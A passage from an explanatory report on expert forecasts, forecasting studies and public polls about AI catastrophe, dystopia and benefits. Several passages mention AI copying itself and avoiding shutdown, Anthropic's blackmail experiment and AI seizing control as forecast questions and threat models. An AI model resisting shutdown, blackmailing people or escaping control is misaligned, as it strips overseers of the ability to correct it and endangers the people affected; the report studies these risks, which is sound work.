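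Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, avoided the problem by having people estimate the risk under an assumed scenario. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The conditional medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the overall medians from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

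| Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall, with no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Readers can combine the conditional figures with their own view of how fast AI will improve. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, and all other progress is treated as slow, the risk by 2100 is *p* × 10% + (1 − *p*) × 2%.

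| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

A person who raises their probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should double their estimate of the risk. But their estimate can't go above 10% or below 2% because of their view about speed alone. To go outside that range, they have to disagree with the median expert about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

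The formula leaves out moderate progress, which probably carries a risk between those of slow and rapid progress. If that risk is 5%, and the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 25%, 50% and 25%, the total risk is 0.5% + 2.5% + 2.5%, or 5.5%, compared with 4% from the simpler formula. Medians from different questions also need not fit together exactly, as in AI Impacts' survey. The experts' overall figure of 5% is at least compatible with these results.

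The average person's chance of dying in a catastrophe is lower than the chance that it happens, unless it would kill everyone. For example, if a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and would kill exactly a tenth of humanity at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1%.

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later, even though AI had improved faster than expected in between. LEAP's experts come from more professions, and few if any experts answered both surveys, so the drop probably has more to do with whom the institute asked than with experts becoming less worried.

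The size of the disaster a forecast asks about matters at least as much. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts estimated a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's much lower estimate, 0.3% by 2030, is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, so an event that killed 50 million would not count. The one-in-five estimate also covers cases where AI gains a dangerous capability that nobody uses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that the experts in the same study gave each of 24 risks a more than 5% chance of catastrophic results.

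LEAP's forecasters also expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by then. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

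Some forecasters thought that disasters like these would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet LEAP's criteria, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments are willing to intervene.

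The institute has also started asking AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both more than double the experts' figures. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July, one model matched the superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones. The models also aren't an independent check on human opinion, because they learned from human writing, including many of the same arguments about AI risk.

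### Democracies that turn authoritarian

Dystopia is different from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because a dystopia need not kill anyone and the survivors of a catastrophe might still be free. The question closest to dystopia, in Wave 9, was how many of the world's ten largest economies will be rated authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. China and Russia have that rating now.

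Without assuming any scenario, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will also become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

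This risk is much larger than the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 under the same scenario, and it would arrive sooner. For someone living in one of the eight countries, it may be the most relevant number LEAP has produced. But it is not the probability of dystopia as defined here, because an authoritarian government might fall after ten years, and six of the eight democracies might survive. The question also does not cover gradual disempowerment, which could happen in a country that still holds free elections.

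*The Extinction Tournament* tried to infer a broader answer from forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. It interpreted them as showing that most forecasters expected superintelligence without a giant catastrophe, but saw a much higher chance of a society that is bad to live in. The post warns that this interpretation depends on assumptions about how several separate questions relate to each other. Because it also dates from 2023, it is little more than a reason for forecasters to ask about dystopia directly.

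### Health and wealth without more happiness

In Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, respondents answered questions about the benefits of AI. The figures below are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
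| Life expectancy in the United States, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. If growth stayed at 5%, incomes would double in 14 years instead of 35. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2050 will be at least 10%.

These are large gains, but well short of the 150-year lifespans and 20% growth in poor countries that Amodei hopes for. LEAP's median expert expects developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid, about the same as in the 2000s. Some forecasters thought AI and robots would bring factories back to rich countries, which would deprive poorer countries of their usual way of moving workers into better-paid jobs. Many also doubted that new treatments alone would end diseases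 that persist because of poverty and weak health systems.

Forecasters expected almost no change in life satisfaction. In the Gallup World Poll, people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average is 5.44 and has hardly changed in over a decade. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, and none was above 6.1 under any scenario. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 had changed the average much. Some also thought that a few people would keep most of the new wealth, or that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

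A flat average would disappoint anyone who expects abundance to make people happy, but it is also hard to reconcile with a dystopia in which most people live badly and know it. It could be consistent with a comfortable dystopia, because people who have lost all influence over their future might still rate their lives at 5.5. The average could also stay flat if some countries became much happier and others much less happy. And since it has been so stable, forecasters may simply have extended the trend, a method that fails when something unprecedented happens.

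## Studies of why informed forecasters disagree

After the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters were still far apart on the risk of extinction. They may have misunderstood each other's arguments, disagreed about how AI would develop, or had different ways of thinking about rare events in general. Researchers have since run three small studies that help separate these explanations.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

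In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved this second group.

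The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so the main forecasts leave out most dystopias.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

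Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the remaining gap. In a final survey, each group's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other group's own list. The groups also disagreed on a question that didn't depend on whether a few people might survive. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%.

The project provides less evidence on whether argument can persuade people in general, because the organisers picked participants for their opposing views and the sceptics had already debated for months in the tournament without becoming worried.

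### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by about 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues explain the value of a crux with an invented forecaster, Alice, who gives an existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. She will raise her estimate to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her current 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%). She therefore expects the answer to change her estimate, up or down, by an average of 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

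The study itself uses a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one, an answer is worth *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The question's value is the average of the two answers' values, weighted by how likely each answer is. Alice's question is worth about 2% as much as being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would still place it among the concerned group's best questions.

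A crux can also bring two people closer together. The best one for this purpose was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. These are the forecasts of a typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael:

| Chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
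|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that testers will find the abilities, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. The study combines these into 22.2%. The expected gap between their forecasts after testing is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than now. On its logarithmic scale, the study puts the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points. So the best crux would remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement, mostly because Yael would become less worried if testers found nothing. If testers did find the abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points.

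Sceptics could still change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would bring the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%.

Evidence might still settle the dispute despite the small values. The organisers did not ask how forecasters would react to several surprises at once, and several together might persuade someone who would not be persuaded by one.

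For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people who think like its own members would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Several popular topics had no informative value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy grows by 4% a year and whether the government requires companies to test AI systems before release.

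The conditional forecasts are shaky. Concerned participants were asked how high the risk would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, it was 17%, which is below the group's starting estimate. One member answered 90% and another 6%.

### Disagreement about timing and disagreement about outcome

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and median well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

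| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of them in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The totals for the whole thousand years are similar, but the concerned group expects most of the danger this century and the sceptics expect most of it later. The groups also disagree about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median answer of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

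Yet both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Sceptics expected centuries to pass between that point and AI dominance, for several reasons. The last few per cent of tasks might take a very long time to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and societies might choose not to use some systems or find them too expensive.

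Timing is only part of the disagreement. The concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the longer list of harms is less than five times theirs (35% against 7.6%). Most of the concerned group's 35% is the chance of extinction, whereas the sceptics thought extinction by 2100 extremely unlikely, so almost all of their 7.6% is for futures in which people survive.

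A forecast for the year 3023 deserves little trust. For parents of a child born now, the period before 2100 matters most, and the forecasts for that period are still far apart, at 7.6% and 35%.

### Whether ignorance explains low concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

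The respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Many people held a mixture of the two views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

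Field also asked how well respondents knew technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI with almost any goal would seek power and its own survival. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

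Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers read about them as part of their job, and if all of them knew the term, they would make up more than two-fifths of the respondents who did.

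Someone can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of respondents thought that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

An experiment within the survey is a better test. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only about five minutes of reading, which is too little to learn a field.

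The 2023 sceptics had 80 hours, a reading list and question sessions with specialists, and still hardly changed their minds, so ignorance can't explain their view. It may still explain why some researchers who have never thought about the subject are calm. Testing that would require randomly assigning some researchers to a proper course on AI safety, then comparing their opinions with the others' months later.

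### The pilot study on AI that speeds up AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would happen if AI began to do AI research. They first estimated the chance that progress would triple in speed, so that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The organisers measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

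The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' figure barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about speed was therefore about whether AI will soon be able to do such projects, and researchers can test that.

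The two groups disagreed, however, about the consequences. The organisers asked how likely four extreme events were, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher figures when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. They may have been picturing different things, because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. There were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

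### The parts of the disagreement

Events have tested forecasters' beliefs about the speed of progress more than any other part of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the experts and superforecasters on its panel made similar forecasts on most questions, with the experts expecting more progress where they differed. Both groups have tended to underestimate progress. The median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of the hard problems in a programming test by the end of 2030, and an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

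In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize Problem or one of a few other famous mathematics problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether this is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The 2023 forecasters did not expect such a result to be a warning sign. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant put it at 20% if AI succeeded and about 24% if it didn't. The proof is strong evidence against slow progress in intellectual work, but the sceptics' case for a long delay also relied on robots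 and slow adoption, and the proof is not evidence about either.

The groups also disagreed about whether capable AI would seek power at humanity's expense. The sceptics argued that harmful goals are a small share of all possible goals. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that AI could wipe people out as a side effect of using the planet's resources, and that limits on well-behaved systems would not stop a system without them. Experiments since 2023, such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, have given the sceptics some of the practical demonstrations they wanted, but have not shown AI trying to take control of the world.

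Beliefs about institutions were less clear. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group gave a 65% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and the sceptics gave 15%. When participants spent an hour on a version requiring five policies, the concerned group gave 36% and the sceptics 50%. The groups differed more consistently on whether society's response would be good enough. Sceptics expected people to react to visible harm and thought imperfect safeguards would help a lot, whereas concerned participants thought competition would make companies reckless. New safety laws and the calls for a slowdown in 2026 are some evidence for the sceptics, but companies are still building more powerful systems, and no government has yet had to respond to an AI disaster that killed thousands of people.

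These disputes rest on different starting assumptions about rare disasters. Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list everything that must go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had the same dispute over multiplying probabilities. The sceptics also started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. A few years without a catastrophe cannot settle the disagreement, because both groups thought a catastrophe was unlikely that soon.

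Experimental results can bring forecasters closer together on questions narrower than human extinction, which no trial can test. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. After forecasters saw results from the trial and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range. Some may have copied the others, but the 2023 participants also knew one another's views and still disagreed widely.

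Finally, people disagree about what counts as a bad future because they have different values. Some participants in 2023 did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world. This is a judgement about what matters, so no event could prove them wrong. The organisers avoided this disagreement by asking about well-being on a scale from 0 to 10. On that scale, a comfortable world in which people have no say could count as a success.

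| Median probability by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI in use, median well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, median well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI, e.g. for a global surveillance state | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |

The concerned group gave much higher probabilities than the sceptics to both extinction and a wonderful future. The sceptics gave higher probabilities to both kinds of miserable survival. These differences are small and come from 22 people, but the sceptics' dismissal of extinction offers little comfort to someone who mainly fears that a child will grow up under AI-run surveillance.

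## Public opinion polls by age, country and expertise

Most people deciding whether to have children have never joined a forecasting tournament or worked on AI, but pollsters have often asked for their views on it. Americans in particular are more pessimistic about AI than the people who build it, and young people have become much more worried in the past two years.

### Rising concern among young Americans

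Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

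| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

The overall figure has barely changed since 2023 because age groups moved in opposite directions. Adults under 30 used to be the least concerned, but a majority are now more concerned than excited, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen by 12 points. Pew Research Center (2026) worded the question slightly differently in 2021 but has kept it the same since, so the wording did not cause these shifts.

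In the same survey, 73% of adults under 30 also expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among all adults, the share rose from 64% to 71%.

Unfamiliarity can't explain the change, because younger adults use AI more than older adults but are more pessimistic about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 57% of Americans under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

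Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI had cooled most among young adults. Polls disagree on whether young people are now more pessimistic than older people. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, but in May CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. A European Commission survey found that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026).

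### Experts and the public on the same questions

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. Pew published the comparison in April 2025.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
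| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |

The experts know the technology better, but they also earn their living from it. The 76% who expect to benefit may be right about their own lives, but that may say little about how AI will affect other people. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country, so the overall figure depends partly on how many men work in the field.

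People can be excited about AI and still think the risk is high. Many of the optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey saw a real chance of an extremely bad outcome. Pew's comparison therefore does not show that experts consider a catastrophe less likely than the public does.

The public's expectations of AI over the next 20 years have hardly changed. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% expected it to have a positive effect on society, 40% a negative one, and 31% an equal mixture. Experts' views may have changed more since 2024, given that most AI researchers in the newer survey favoured a slowdown or a halt.

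Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on 5,154 adults, reports that using AI seems to raise people's confidence in their knowledge of AI considerably faster than it raises the knowledge itself. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, heavy users were less likely than non-users to take a negative view of AI's effects (34% compared with 46%). But when YouGov asked in 2023 about AI ending humanity, 63% of frequent users were concerned, compared with 37% of people who had never used it.

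### Why some countries are more hopeful

The Ipsos poll *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited or nervous. The two feelings were almost equally common, and were often reported by the same people. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

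Pew found a similar pattern in 2025. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was 50% in the United States and lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed, including South Korea, where it was 16%.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI. It says that over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. That figure is weaker evidence of optimism than it sounds, because some of those people may expect the change to be for the worse.

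One explanation for the real differences is recent economic growth. People whose families became much richer within a generation may expect the next technology to continue the trend. In an earlier survey of 30 countries, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where most people thought it would help the economy. But expecting AI to help the economy is part of being optimistic about it, so this doesn't show that past growth causes the optimism. Latin Americans are also relatively positive about AI, even though their economies had grown slowly for a decade.

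Trust in government is a somewhat better-supported explanation. In the 30-country survey, an average of 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, whereas 67% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they had little or no confidence in theirs to do it effectively. The change of president in the United States provides a rough test. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023, under a Democratic president, to 61% in September 2026, under a Republican one. The rise among liberals, whose side had lost power, fits this explanation, but concern should also have fallen among conservatives, and it went only from 45% to 44%.

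The media's effect on opinion is harder to test, because researchers would need to compare countries' news coverage as well as their opinions. In the United States, alarming coverage surged in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation. But at the end of the month, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Years of such coverage might still affect opinion.

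Ipsos polls people online, and in countries such as India and Indonesia its respondents are wealthier, more urban and better educated than the general population. This probably exaggerates optimism there. Online sampling can't explain the results for South Korea, where nearly everyone is online and Pew interviews people by telephone.

Most of these poll questions are about products and daily life, and people who like an AI app can still doubt that their grandchildren will be free. The answers are therefore not evidence that AI will turn out better in Asia.

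### Extinction and loss of control

The results of American polls about AI ending humanity differ widely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll for Politico. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. YouGov and Quinnipiac also published their own polls.

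| Poll | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | "Significant" risk that AI destroys humanity, or "almost certain" | 37% |
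| The same poll | 2,064 adults | At least a "moderate" risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The warnings in September may have raised the last three figures, but they cannot explain why the Yahoo News figure from a year earlier is about twice The Argument's. The two September polls, published two weeks apart, suggest that wording may matter a lot. Depending on the question, 37% of Americans see a serious risk of AI destroying humanity, or 73% fear for human survival.

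As with the researchers' ratings of worrying scenarios, the level of concern people report in these polls is not a probability. Nadia, the invented respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance, could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction is not likely. She would be among the 73% and the 63%, but not the 37% or the 27%.

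Even when a poll asks for a probability, anchoring can affect the answers, as Karger and colleagues found, and so can persuasion. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls in which people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument that AI is risky, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though many found the argument fairly compelling. This was probably because AI Impacts had printed counterarguments underneath. Estimates that a short text can change were probably not settled.

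People may also hold a frightening belief without giving it much attention. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. Some may also feel powerless or have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. An older poll by the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

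Loss of control is closer to the dystopias defined earlier. In the Yahoo News poll, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Since 53% expected it to destroy humanity, at least 10% expected a loss of control without destruction. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Those worried about people using AI could have had a surveillance state in mind, but also fraud.

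### Answers from people without an opinion

Many people will answer a question they have never considered unless the pollster lets them say they haven't. Pew and AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, both asked in 2026 about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the share saying "about right".

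| Speed of AI development | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, so its poll seems to have no equivalent of Pew's "not sure" group. Its two less popular answers total 14 points more than the same answers in Pew's poll. Some opinions may have changed in the seven months between the polls, but much of the apparent support for the current pace may come from people with no firm view. The majority who think AI is moving too fast is nearly the same size in both polls, which makes it one of the more reliable findings.

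Offering a middle option can change the results even more. On 11 March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 44% of 6,594 respondents optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic. In the Annenberg survey, from February and March, 17% were positive and 42% negative, while 32% chose an equal mixture of the two. People with mixed feelings may lean towards optimism when they have to choose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose of using leading questions to test messages for Democratic candidates, but questions meant to raise anxiety about AI would not obviously make people more optimistic.

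The two surveys also had opposite results for young people. People aged 18 to 34 were the most optimistic age group in Blue Rose's survey, whereas those aged 18 to 29 were the most negative in Annenberg's, with 53% negative and 9% positive. Blue Rose used online panels, while Annenberg and Pew recruit their panels by random sampling, so Annenberg's and Pew's results probably represent young Americans better. However, Annenberg's figures come from only 222 young adults, and Pew has stronger evidence of a change because it has asked the same question for years.

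Even an accurate measure of everyday worries would not show how many people expect a dystopia. In YouGov's March poll, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, about twice the share concerned that it would end the human race. Someone who expects AI to eliminate half of all jobs may be imagining mass poverty or a society rich enough to support people who don't work, and Pew's 71% figure on jobs does not separate the two views.

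## Psychological studies of dystopian expectations

Polls show how many people fear the future, but not why some fear it and others with much the same information don't. Psychologists have looked for reasons in people's beliefs about how the world will end, their personalities, common errors of judgement, and what they have recently read or heard.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

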